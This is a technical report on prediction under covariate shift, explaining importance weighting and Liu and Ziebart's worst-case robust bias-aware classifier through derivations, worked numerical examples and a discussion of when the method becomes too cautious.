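# Worst-case prediction under covariate shift as a source of appropriate uncertainty

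## Covariate shift and the problem of overconfident prediction

A machine-learning system learns from examples drawn from a source distribution and makes predictions on examples drawn from a target distribution. Most learning methods assume that the two distributions are the same, but they often differ. *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, gives the example of a self-driving car's image detector trained on clear daylight pictures. It might recognise objects 80% of the time in daylight but only 40% of the time on a rainy night (both figures are illustrative). Ziebart worries less about the lost accuracy than about the detector remaining confident and making "strong predictions that are just inaccurate".

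Worst-case prediction is one proposed remedy. It makes predictions that limit the loss if the new inputs have the most damaging labels that past observations still allow.

### Covariate shift, log loss, entropy and calibration

Suppose the task is to predict whether a video frame contains a pedestrian, and we group the frames crudely, by lighting alone. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Daylight frames | Night frames |
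|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 95% | 5% |
| Share of target | 50% | 50% |
| Density ratio (source ÷ target) | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Importance weight (target ÷ source) | 0.53 | 10 |
| Frames with a pedestrian, in source and target alike | 30% | 10% |

This is covariate shift, in which the inputs are distributed differently in source and target but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. A labelling is a rule that gives the probability of each label for every input. Under covariate shift, the same true labelling applies to both populations. The overall share of frames with a pedestrian still falls from 29% to 20% because the mix of frames changes.

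The pattern is common outside driving. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) mentions surveys whose response rates vary with people's characteristics and medical results from an unrepresentative group of patients. Lenders know who defaulted only among the customers they gave credit to. In each case covariate shift is an assumption, and it can fail. For example, a dark blur is less likely to be a pedestrian on an empty road at three in the morning than in a tunnel at noon, so the relationship between inputs and labels changes along with the inputs.

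Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the label that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a fifty-fifty guess between two labels has a loss of exactly 1 bit whichever label occurs. If a detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits when there is a pedestrian and 3.32 bits when there is none. At 99%, the loss when there is no pedestrian rises to 6.64 bits.

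Entropy is the average log loss a prediction would incur if its probabilities were right. A 90% prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while a fifty-fifty prediction has 1 bit, the most possible with two labels. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the detector is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 frames to which it gives a 90% probability of a pedestrian should contain one.

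When a prediction is overconfident, its average loss exceeds its entropy. Suppose that at night only 60 of every 100 such frames contain a pedestrian. The entropy of the prediction is still 0.47 bits, but the average loss is now 1.42 bits, which is higher than the 1 bit that a 50% prediction would give.

### Why confidence persists where the data run out

Logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, assumes that the log-odds of a label are a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose there is a single input x, all the source examples lie between −1 and 1, and the fitted log-odds are 2x. At x = 1, the edge of the data, the classifier gives a probability of 88%. At x = 3 it gives 99.8%, and at x = 10 the probability differs from 1 by only about two parts in a billion. No observation supports the last two figures, which follow from the modeller's assumption, made before seeing any data, that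 the log-odds are linear in x.

Another family of models could fit the same source examples equally well and give a quite different answer at x = 10. Liu and Ziebart explain that the source data provide little evidence about labels at the fringes of the source distribution, because those labels could belong to either class with a negligible effect on any average over the source. In their two-dimensional illustration, logistic regression is still highly certain in corners of the plane where the source has hardly any points.

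Neural networks have this problem too. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A path that continues in one direction eventually stays within a single region. The gap between the leading label's score and the others then almost always grows in proportion to distance, so confidence rises towards 100%.

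For photographs the theorem is only suggestive, because pixel values have a fixed range; *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that arbitrarily high confidence is impossible there. To reduce overconfidence on bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues trained the network to give low confidence on examples far from the data, including at the point near each example where its confidence was highest. Confidence far from the data dropped without reducing accuracy on the original task. But someone has to choose the stand-in inputs on which the network is trained to give low confidence.

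### Importance weighting

The usual statistical treatment of covariate shift makes source examples stand in for target examples. Write s(x) for the source density at an input and t(x) for the target density. The average loss on the target is

Σ t(x) × loss(x) = Σ s(x) × [t(x) / s(x)] × loss(x).

Multiplying each source example's loss by its importance weight, w(x) = t(x)/s(x), and averaging over the source gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss. If the pedestrian detector's average loss is 0.3 bits per frame by day and 1.4 at night, its unweighted source average is only 0.36 bits. The weighted average is 0.85 bits, which matches its average loss on the target. The method requires the source to have some density wherever the target does, because weighting can't correct for kinds of input that the source never produces.

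Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that if no member of the model family matches the true labelling, weighting by t(x)/s(x) is best in the limit of many examples. The fitted model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights push its errors towards inputs that are rare in the target. If the family does contain the true labelling, unweighted fitting is best in the limit. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between uniform weights and t(x)/s(x).

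The method can be unreliable with finite samples. Of 100 source frames, about five are night frames. Each has weight 10, so together they carry roughly half the total weight. A sample of 20 frames has a 36% chance of containing no night frames.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, consider a harsher case. Source and target are bell curves with the same centre, but the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target of 10. An example at the centre gets a weight of 0.1, one three source standard deviations out gets 8.6, and one four out gets 275. Hardly any examples fall that far out, yet those few determine which classifier scores best, and a fresh sample would contain different ones.

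They also ran an experiment in the plane, in which the learner used importance weights to choose a separating line. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 of the target's, learning converged fairly quickly. At a ratio of 0.3, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, and it varied widely over the 40 runs.

What separates the two cases is the second moment of the weights under the source distribution:

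E_source[w²] = Σ t(x)² / s(x) < ∞.

Cortes and colleagues prove that when this sum is finite, the weighted loss converges to the target loss for all the classifiers under comparison at once (provided the class is not too rich), even if the weights have no upper limit. For bell curves, the condition holds when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's, so a ratio of 0.75 satisfies it and 0.3 falls well short. The condition is stated differently in later papers; Liu and Ziebart, for instance, require a finite first moment of the weights under the target. That is the same sum, since averaging t(x)/s(x) over the target gives Σ t(x)²/s(x).

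The sum can be large even when it is finite. In the pedestrian example it is 5.26, and the main error term in Cortes and colleagues' bound for a single classifier with bounded weights grows with √(5.26/m), where m is the number of examples. The shift therefore has about the same effect as discarding four-fifths of the sample. A matching lower bound, for classes that include an always-wrong classifier, shows that a better proof would not remove this dependence. Capping the largest weights, a common practice, does not reliably help either. In the same experimental setting, capping changed nothing until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Averaging the weights within bands of similar size did speed up learning. All these results assume the weights are known, but in practice they must be estimated.

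Even with well-behaved weights, a reweighted logistic regression still fits a straight line to the log-odds and extrapolates it beyond the data. The weights only change which examples determine the line. Liu and Ziebart observe that fitting mainly to a few heavily weighted points often produces overly optimistic confidence on the target distribution.

### What appropriate uncertainty could mean

A predictor should be less confident at night, but it is hard to say how much less, because "appropriate" uncertainty can mean at least three things.

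One goal is calibration on the target, so that when the detector gives 90% at night, it is right nine times in ten. Another is to keep the predictor's average loss on the target below a known limit, whichever labelling turns out to be true. A third is to let the predictor express uncertainty, either by spreading its probabilities evenly or by abstaining, which means declining to answer and incurring a penalty.

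Calibration and good worst-case performance can conflict. Suppose a predictor's only input is whether a frame comes from day or night. If 10% of night frames contain a pedestrian, answering "10%" for every night frame is perfectly calibrated and gives an average log loss of 0.47 bits. But if the source data has only a handful of night frames, the 10% is a guess. If the true rate is 60%, the same answer gives an average loss of 2.05 bits. Answering "50%" gives a loss of exactly 1 bit whatever the true rate, but it is miscalibrated at both 10% and 60%.

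A 50% prediction is also a poor way to express ignorance, because it can have different causes. A predictor might give 50% to a half-hidden figure because people shown thousands of similar frames split evenly, and 50% to an unlit frame because its training data contained nothing like it. More data would change only the second prediction. Abstention separates the two cases if the rule for abstaining tracks missing evidence, but a detector that avoids mistakes at night by abstaining on every night frame is useless at night.

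Checking calibration on the target distribution requires target labels, which are usually unavailable. An upper bound on the loss can be computed without them, but it is guaranteed to hold only if the true labelling is among those the predictor was designed to guard against.

### The pessimistic question

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, started a grant programme for AI safety research. Its first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Ziebart was one of them, and his profile at the University of Illinois at Chicago lists the grant as "Towards Safer Inductive Learning".

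In his project summary, printed in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Ziebart began by noting that "I don't know" is a safe and appropriate answer that people give to many questions. He wrote that statistical models tend to become more certain in the same situations where people become less certain, and he blamed widely used modelling assumptions. He proposed to ask what is the "worst-case possible for predictive data that still matches with previous experiences", rather than engineer fixes into existing methods. In this report's terms, the predictive data are the target inputs with their unknown labels, the previous experiences are the source observations, and the answer is a worst-case labelling.

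In the technical abstract, Ziebart proposed an adversarial formulation of prediction under covariate shift with penalties that depend on the mistake, so that missing a pedestrian could count for more than braking at a shadow. Ziebart planned to analyse the approach theoretically and test it on standard prediction tasks and in active learning, where the learner picks which examples people should label. Active learning is a natural test because the learner's choices create covariate shift.

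In his talk *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, Ziebart (2017) described ordinary training as minimising an approximate loss on exact data, and adversarial training as minimising the exact loss on approximate data. Ordinary training keeps the labels as they are and replaces the loss that matters, such as the number of mistakes, with a substitute that is easier to optimise. Adversarial training keeps the original loss and lets the labels vary within what the observations allow. Ziebart granted that the two are sometimes equivalent for log loss, but claimed that pessimism is safer or better in general, with benefits for theoretical guarantees, unusual losses and active learning. He listed effective active learning in high dimensions and a stronger theory of robust active learning among the unsolved problems.

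The 2018 interview describes a more ambitious goal but offers less evidence for it. Ziebart wanted systems that notice their uncertainty and ask questions, or slow down when there is no time to ask. Davey reports a gain of over 16% on an object-detection task against the best data-augmentation method. That gain came from training on noisy object outlines, like those people produce when they disagree about where an object ends. The experiment therefore dealt with ambiguous labels and did not test what happens when a detector moves from day to night. Davey also notes that the work had not yet left training settings.

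The grant's question also leaves open what it means for a labelling to "match" past observations. If the labelling only has to agree with the labels of frames already seen, it can label new frames in any way, and the safe prediction for them is always fifty-fifty. If it has to follow a fitted logistic regression everywhere, there is no worse case to guard against, and the old overconfidence returns. The year before the grant, Liu and Ziebart had already used an intermediate requirement, that a labelling reproduce certain averages measured on the source. The resulting predictor moves towards fifty-fifty as source examples become scarce relative to target ones.

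## How the worst-case labelling is defined and solved

Liu and Ziebart's predictor is the solution to a two-player game. The predictor chooses label probabilities for every input. A hypothetical adversary then chooses, among the labellings that agree with the source observations, the one that maximizes the predictor's average log loss on target inputs.

### The rules of the game

Whether a labelling agrees with the source depends on one or more features, which the modeller picks. A feature f(x, y) is a number that depends on an input and its label. A labelling agrees with the source if it reproduces the source average of every feature. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the adversary gives to label y at input x, and c for the source average. The condition is

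Σ_x s(x) Σ_y q(y|x) f(x, y) = c.

In Liu and Ziebart's simplest illustration, the inputs are points in the plane, the labels are +1 and −1, and the features are the label itself and the label times each coordinate. The adversary must preserve the average of each feature but can otherwise relabel regions of the plane freely.

We can solve a smaller example by hand. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, A and B, and the only feature is the label, +1 or −1. Group A makes up 90% of the source but only 20% of the target, and group B makes up the rest of each. The source average of the label is 0.6, so 80% of source labels are +1. If a and b are the probabilities of +1 in the two groups, the adversary has to satisfy

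0.9a + 0.1b = 0.8.

The value of b can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because a can adjust between 0.89 and 0.78 to keep the source average the same. The source average restricts a to a narrow range but doesn't restrict b at all, even though most of the target is in B.

Write p(y|x) for the predictor's probabilities. The predictor looks for the p that makes

max over allowed q of Σ_x t(x) Σ_y q(y|x) [−log p(y|x)]

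as small as possible. The source density s appears in the constraint and the target density t in the score, and this difference is what makes the classifier respond to the shift. The predictor can choose any probabilities at all, including ones that no logistic regression could produce. The adversary controls only the labels. Earlier minimax treatments of covariate shift, as Liu and Ziebart note, took the target inputs to be unknown and guarded against the worst distribution of those.

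### Why the solution has maximum entropy

The game has an older form without inputs. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, imagined an observer encoding the states of a physical system. The observer chooses a code, nature chooses a distribution from those consistent with what is known about the system, and the observer's loss is the average codeword length. An ideal code gives a state of probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, so the average code length is an average log loss. Topsøe assumed that the set of consistent distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and that their entropies have an upper limit. He proved that the lowest loss the observer can guarantee is then the largest entropy in the set (or the limit that the entropies approach), and that exactly one code achieves it.

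If the adversary moved first, the predictor would know the labelling q, and its best reply would be to predict q itself. Its average loss would then be the entropy of q, so the adversary would choose the allowed labelling with the highest entropy. The theorem shows that the order of moves makes no difference, even though in the actual game the predictor moves first and the adversary can exploit its prediction.

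Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, gave a short proof for log loss and extended the result to other losses, each with its own version of entropy. They were careful not to present it as an argument for pessimism. They wrote that minimax methods have their own problems and that choosing the maximum-entropy distribution can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

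A classifier sees an input before it predicts. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, proved the version needed here. They held the distribution of inputs fixed and let the labels vary within a convex set. Under regularity conditions, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss is the best reply to the labelling with the highest conditional entropy, which is the entropy of the label probabilities averaged over the inputs. For Liu and Ziebart's game, those inputs come from the target, so the problem is to maximise

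−Σ_x t(x) Σ_y q(y|x) log q(y|x)

while matching the feature averages on the source. The adversary would like to make every label a fifty-fifty guess, but the source averages usually prevent this, so some predictions have to be confident. Confidence costs the least entropy at inputs that are common in the source and rare in the target, and the solution concentrates it there.

*The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) gives general conditions under which the order of play does not matter: both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets, and the loss is continuous, linear in nature's choice and convex in the decision-maker's. Log loss fails the continuity condition because it becomes infinite when a label occurs that the predictor gave zero probability. Grünwald and Dawid's direct argument, which the next subsection adapts, avoids this difficulty.

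The predictor and the adversary end up with identical probabilities under log loss, but not under every loss. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) examines a family of losses that ranges from log loss to mean absolute error. Under mean absolute error, the worst-case labelling spreads its probability evenly over every label to which the classifier gives nonzero probability. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) treats covariate shift with a loss that counts mistakes. The predictor and the adversary then play a small matrix game at each input, which linear programming can solve.

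### Deriving the classifier

One of the reviewers of Liu and Ziebart's 2014 paper complained that the formula for the classifier "comes out of the blue". It follows from one derivative. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint (a vector if there are several features) and a multiplier μ(x) to the requirement that the probabilities at each input add up to 1. The quantity to maximise becomes

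−Σ_x t(x) Σ_y q(y|x) log q(y|x) + θ·[Σ_x s(x) Σ_y q(y|x) f(x, y) − c] + Σ_x μ(x) [Σ_y q(y|x) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to a single probability q(y|x) to zero gives

−t(x) [log q(y|x) + 1] + s(x) θ·f(x, y) + μ(x) = 0.

Dividing by t(x) and rearranging,

log q(y|x) = [s(x)/t(x)] θ·f(x, y) + terms that are the same for every label.

Write r(x) = s(x)/t(x) for the density ratio. Taking exponentials and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier:

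q(y|x) = exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y)).

The density ratio is in the exponent because the derivative weights the entropy by the target density and the constraint by the source density.

This is the labelling with the highest entropy. To check that it is also the best prediction, suppose the predictor announces it and the adversary replies with some other allowed labelling q′. The loss on label y at input x is log Z(x) − r(x) θ·f(x, y), so the average loss on the target is

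Σ_x t(x) log Z(x) − θ·Σ_x t(x) r(x) Σ_y q′(y|x) f(x, y).

Since t(x) r(x) = s(x), the second sum is the source average of the feature, which equals c for every allowed labelling. The loss therefore equals the entropy of the predictor's own probabilities, whatever the adversary does. If the predictor chooses any other probabilities, the adversary can respond with the maximum-entropy labelling, and the loss will be at least that entropy.

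The argument works only if some finite θ reproduces the source averages. Such a θ may not exist when an average is at its most extreme possible value, for example when every observed label is +1.

### How the density ratio controls confidence

With two labels, the log-odds are the density ratio times an ordinary linear score. A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98% when the ratio is 1, and to 60% when the ratio is 0.1. As the ratio approaches zero, the exponent approaches zero for every label and the prediction approaches uniform. The method can therefore make predictions even for kinds of input that never occur in the source, where importance weighting fails.

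If the ratio equals 1 everywhere, source and target have the same distribution of inputs. The formula then reduces to logistic regression when the features are the label multiplied by each input variable. Farnia and Tse derive logistic regression in this way from log loss, and linear regression from squared error. Logistic regression is therefore already a worst-case predictor for a target that resembles its source. It is overconfident on other targets because it still uses a ratio of 1.

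Ratios far above 1 have the opposite effect. For a given θ, predictions become extremely certain where the target density approaches zero. Few target inputs fall there, but Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) warn in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* that the predictions for those few may be badly overconfident. They also note that the method requires the target to have some density wherever the source does. Importance weighting instead requires the source to have some density wherever the target does.

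Because the ratio is never negative, it changes how confident a prediction is but not which label is most probable. Segovia-Martín and colleagues note that a user who wants only that label can ignore the ratio once θ is known. The shift still affects the label indirectly, because the ratio is used to fit θ.

### Fitting θ without target labels

The best θ minimises the log loss on the target under the true labelling P. Nobody has the target labels, so this looks impossible to compute. But when we substitute the formula for the classifier, the loss becomes

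L(θ) = Σ_x t(x) log Z(x) − θ·Σ_x t(x) r(x) Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y).

The true labels enter only through the last sum. Since t(x) r(x) = s(x), that sum is the average of the feature over labelled source data, namely c. This step depends on covariate shift, because P(y|x) must be the same in the source and the target. Differentiating L gives

gradient = Σ_x s(x) Σ_y q(y|x) f(x, y) − c.

The gradient is the feature average that the classifier predicts for the source, minus the actual source average. Computing it requires the source inputs, their labels and the density ratio at those inputs.

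Liu and Ziebart's algorithm starts from θ = 0, where every prediction is uniform. In each round it computes the classifier's probabilities at the source inputs, averages the features under those probabilities, and moves θ in proportion to the gap between the measured averages and the predicted ones. It stops when the gap is small. Since L is convex, the search can't get stuck in a local minimum.

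Importance weighting also tries to minimise the target loss, but it replaces the loss with a weighted sum over source examples. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, contrast this with the robust method, which estimates only the gradient, using unweighted source averages. Standard bounds can control the sampling error of these averages, and because they are unweighted, a few examples with huge weights can't dominate the fit.

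The density ratio remains a weak point because every probability depends on it, and Liu and Ziebart treated its estimation as a separate problem. If the estimated ratio at some input is ten times too large, the log-odds there are also ten times too large, for the same θ.

### Solving the two-group example

The density ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in group A and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 in group B. The only feature is the label, so θ is a single number. The log-odds of +1 are 2 × 4.5 × θ = 9θ in A and 2 × 0.125 × θ = 0.25θ in B.

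At θ = 0, the predicted average label is 0, which is 0.6 below the measured average. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves to 0.06. The classifier now gives +1 a probability of 0.63 in A and 0.504 in B, the predicted average label is 0.24, and the next step takes θ to 0.096. θ settles at about 0.178, where the log-odds are 1.60 in A and 0.044 in B, a ratio of 36 to 1, the same as 4.5 to 0.125. The probabilities of +1 are then 0.832 in A and 0.511 in B, and their source average is 0.9 × 0.832 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.80, which matches the source data.

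| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Source share | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Target share | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Density ratio | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Importance weight | 0.22 | 8 |
| **Probability of +1** | | |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Importance weighting, if the one B example is +1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Importance weighting, if the one B example is −1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Robust classifier | 0.83 | 0.51 |

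The ordinary classifier can't tell the groups apart with this feature, so it gives both a probability of 0.80. Importance weighting also has to give both groups the same probability, and with little data that probability depends heavily on chance. For example, a sample of ten source examples might have eight labelled +1 and two labelled −1, with nine from A and one from B. Each A example then has weight 0.22 and the B example has weight 8, out of a total of 10.

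If the B example is +1, seven of the A examples are too, and the weighted share of +1 is (7 × 0.22 + 8)/10 = 0.96. If the B example is −1, eight of the A examples are +1, and the share is (8 × 0.22)/10 = 0.18. The label of the B example therefore determines whether the predicted probability of +1 is 0.96 or 0.18 for every input.

The robust classifier gives 0.83 and 0.51 in both cases because it uses the labels only through their sample average, which is 0.6 each time.

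This example also shows that large density ratios can make the predictions only so certain. As A's share of the target shrinks towards zero, its density ratio grows without bound, but θ shrinks too, because A still has to account for nearly all of the source average. A's probability therefore rises only from 0.832 to 0.833.

### Slack in the constraints

So far the source averages have been treated as exact, but in practice they come from a finite sample. Another reviewer asked Liu and Ziebart why matching them exactly was relevant. They replied that exact averages give an upper bound on the target loss, and that relaxing the constraints allows for sampling error.

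With one feature, the relaxed constraint lets the adversary choose any source average between c̃ − ε and c̃ + ε, where c̃ is the sample average and ε is the slack. The adversary uses the slack to make the labels less predictable. When c̃ is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, it moves the average label down to 0.5. The classifier that results satisfies

predicted average = c̃ − ε

whenever θ is positive. This is also the condition for minimising L(θ) + ε|θ|, so allowing slack in the constraint has the same effect as penalising the size of θ. If ε is larger than |c̃|, the adversary can bring the average to zero, θ becomes zero, and every prediction is fifty-fifty.

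Practitioners routinely use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop models from fitting noise. Farnia and Tse likewise interpret the regularisation of ordinary classifiers as enlarging the set of distributions the adversary can choose from. Each feature can have its own slack. In the version by Segovia-Martín and colleagues, a feature whose average is poorly estimated from the sample gets more slack and therefore a heavier penalty.

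(Liu and Ziebart's printed algorithm has a sign error here. Their objective subtracts the penalty, so each upward step should subtract the penalty's gradient, but the listing adds it.)

Liu and Ziebart see the choice of penalty as a practical advantage of their method. The slack only has to cover the sampling error in the source averages, which standard bounds can estimate without target labels. With importance weighting, a suitable penalty also depends on how well the source sample represents the target.

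In the two-group example, the average of ten labels has a standard error of about 0.25. With that much slack, the robust classifier's probability falls from 0.83 to 0.69 in A and stays at 0.51 in B. With a thousand examples the standard error is 0.025, and the probability in A is 0.82.

Importance weighting can have slack too, but the weighted average of ten labels has a standard error of about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Slack of that size lowers the method's prediction from 0.96 to 0.56 if the B example is +1, and changes it to 0.50 if the B example is −1. This removes the extreme predictions, but it also removes nearly all the information the sample gave about A, because both groups share a single probability.

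### A separate feature for each group

More data would not improve the robust classifier's 0.51 in group B, because the average label over both groups contains no information about how the groups differ. If the true probability of +1 were 0.85 in A and 0.35 in B, which is consistent with the source average, the classifier would still give about 0.51 in B even with a million source examples, 100,000 of them from B.

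Suppose the single feature is replaced with two, one equal to the label in A and zero elsewhere, and the other equal to the label in B and zero elsewhere. Their source averages are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03. Only the true labelling satisfies both constraints, so the adversary can no longer trade one group off against the other. The robust classifier gives exactly 0.85 for A and 0.35 for B. The density ratio in B is as small as before, but θ for that group is −2.48, large enough in magnitude to cancel it. An ordinary classifier and importance weighting give the same answers, whatever the target distribution.

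With only ten examples, the same features make the robust classifier as overconfident as the methods it was meant to improve on, because the average for B then depends on one label. Matching that average exactly requires a probability of 1 or 0 for every input in B. No finite θ achieves this, and the loss at those probabilities is infinite if the opposite label ever occurs.

Allowing slack in the constraints can fix this. The standard error of B's feature average is about 0.1. Since B makes up a tenth of the source, a slack of 0.1 in that average lets the adversary move the mean label in B from 1 or −1 to 0, and the prediction returns to 0.50. But an ordinary classifier with the same two features and the same slack also gives 0.50 in B. When each group has its own constraint, the adversary maximises each group's entropy separately, so the target shares make no difference.

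The density ratio matters again under the squared penalty λθ², which Liu and colleagues use. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the one example from B is labelled +1. The robust classifier then gives +1 a probability of 0.69 in B, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary classifier and 0.98 for importance weighting. The robust classifier needs a θ eight times as large as the others do to produce the same log-odds in B, and a squared penalty becomes steeper as θ grows.

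Features therefore play a different role here than in logistic regression, where they determine how the model extrapolates. Liu and Ziebart recommend choosing features that stop the adversary from "pushing" all the certainty away from the target. In their two-dimensional illustration, using only the label and its products with the coordinates as features leaves the predictions quite uncertain even in dense parts of the target. Adding the label's products with the squares and cross-products of the coordinates makes the classifier more certain there.

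## How much the adversary is allowed to change

The main objection to Liu and Ziebart's classifier, which they raised themselves in 2017, is that it can be too cautious. It predicts nearly uniform probabilities wherever source data are sparse, which is almost everywhere when there are many input variables. When they tested it on documents in six categories, its loss was close to that of random guessing.

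The problem arises because density ratios multiply across independent variables. Suppose the inputs are independent, normally distributed variables, each with a target mean half a standard deviation above its source mean. With one variable, the median target input has a density ratio of 0.88. With ten variables, the median is 0.29, and with a hundred, it is about four in a million. A score that gives a probability of 98% at a ratio of 1 gives 97%, 76% and 50% at these three ratios. Refitting θ doesn't help. With a hundred variables, the median source input has a ratio of about 270,000, so a tiny θ is enough to reproduce the source averages.

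Whether this is too cautious depends on what determines the label. If only one of the hundred variables matters, the source covers most of that variable's target range, and someone who knew this could predict with confidence. But the density ratio depends on all the variables, whether or not they affect the label. In the extreme case, the modeller includes the recording date as an input. Every target frame was recorded after every source frame, so every density ratio is zero and every prediction is fifty-fifty.

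The remedies restrict the adversary further. One adds features, and the others change the input distribution over which the feature averages must hold.

### Richer features and kernels

Liu and colleagues illustrate the first remedy with two overlapping populations in the plane. With only the coordinates as features, the robust classifier had a target log loss of 0.74 bits and an entropy of 0.93. With products of the coordinates up to third order, the loss fell to 0.53 and the entropy to 0.73. The extra features helped by leaving the adversary fewer labellings to choose from. They weren't needed to describe the true boundary between the labels, which was a straight line. In both cases the loss was about 0.2 bits below the entropy, so the classifier was still less confident than it could have been.

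The number of features grows quickly. A hundred input variables have about 177,000 products up to third order. A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two such feature lists without writing them out. Using one depends on a result called the representer theorem, by which the best θ is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature lists. The usual theorem applies to a loss averaged over labelled examples, but the robust classifier minimises a target loss for which there are no labelled examples. Liu and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. The score of label y at input x becomes

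r(x) × E_source[a(X, Y) K((x, y), (X, Y))],

where K is the kernel and the coefficients a(X, Y) take the place of θ. The training procedure estimates the expectation from the source sample.

The density ratio r(x) still multiplies the whole score, so for any kernel the prediction is uniform where r(x) is zero. Richer features can make the classifier more informative where source and target overlap, but they can't help with the recording date. They also increase the risk of overfitting, since the learner must estimate many more averages from the same examples.

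### The generalisation distribution

Liu and Ziebart's other remedy changes where the averages must hold. The modeller chooses a generalisation distribution g(x), and the adversary has to reproduce the feature averages over g instead of over the source:

Σ_x g(x) Σ_y q(y|x) f(x, y) = c_g.

The modeller has no labelled sample from g, but can estimate c_g by giving each source example the weight g(x)/s(x). Repeating the earlier derivation with g in place of s in the constraint gives

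q(y|x) ∝ exp([g(x)/t(x)] θ·f(x, y)),

and the gradient for fitting θ is

Σ_x g(x) Σ_y q(y|x) f(x, y) − c_g.

If g = s, the factor in the exponent is the density ratio and every source example has weight 1, so this is the RBA classifier. If g = t, the factor is 1 everywhere and the classifier has the form of logistic regression. Writing P for the true labelling and w(x) = t(x)/s(x) for the importance weight, the gradient is then

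Σ_x s(x) w(x) [Σ_y q(y|x) f(x, y) − Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y)],

which is the gradient of the importance-weighted log loss. Importance weighting is therefore also a worst-case method, but its adversary has to reproduce feature averages over the target.

The two-group example, in which A is common in the source and B in the target, shows the effect of the choice of g. The label is again the only feature. The table assumes exact averages and compares two possible true labellings that both fit the source average. "Halfway" is an equal mixture of source and target.

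| Generalisation distribution | Source (RBA) | Halfway | Target (importance weighting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight on a source example | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| **True probability of +1 is 0.80 in both groups** | | | |
| Predicted probability in A and B | 0.83, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Average target loss (bits) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| **True probability is 0.85 in A and 0.35 in B** | | | |
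| Predicted probability in A and B | 0.83, 0.51 | 0.69, 0.54 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Average target loss (bits) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the groups are alike, a pattern learned mostly from A also holds in B, so moving g towards the target lowers the loss. If they differ, the single feature can't describe both groups, and the same move makes the predictions slightly worse.

Liu and Ziebart describe g as the distribution to which the source features are assumed to generalise. Under covariate shift, however, the true labelling satisfies the constraint for every g that has density only where the source does, so the main risk in choosing a g far from the source is sampling error. Each loss in the table equals the entropy of the predictions, so with exact averages the modeller could compute the loss for each g without target labels and choose the lowest. With only ten examples, the single example from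 B would again dominate the average over the target.

Liu and Ziebart found the same trade-off in a small simulation with noisy labels. Target loss fell as they widened g beyond the source, then rose again when g reached the target.

### Feature views

A single g treats every feature alike, although some variables may shift much less than others. Liu and Ziebart therefore let each feature have its own generalisation distribution. A feature view is a group of features that depend on only some of the input variables. Write x_v for those variables and x_rest for the others. For a view that the modeller expects to carry over, they set

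g_v(x) = s(x_v) t(x_rest | x_v).

Dividing by t(x) = t(x_v) t(x_rest | x_v) leaves

g_v(x)/t(x) = s(x_v)/t(x_v).

The features in this view are now multiplied only by the density ratio of their own variables, while features in the remaining views keep the full ratio s(x)/t(x). In the hundred-variable example, making each variable its own view raises the median factor from four in a million to 0.88. A recording date no longer affects features that don't use it.

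But the source examples now need the weights

g_v(x)/s(x) = t(x_rest | x_v)/s(x_rest | x_v).

If the view's own variables have the same distribution in source and target, this is the full importance weight, so the method treats the view exactly as importance weighting would. With a hundred shifted variables, each view's weights depend on the other 99. The second moment of these weights, which determines the error in Cortes and colleagues' bound, is about 56 billion. The method avoids tiny factors in the exponent only by reintroducing enormous weights on the data. For the recording date, the weights are undefined because the source contains no frames from the later period.

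Dropping the weights is safe if the label depends only on the variables in the view, because the weights then don't affect the average in the limit of many examples. But covariate shift doesn't imply that the label depends only on those variables. If the mix of day and night frames changes, the share of upright silhouettes that are pedestrians can change too, even if such silhouettes remain equally common.

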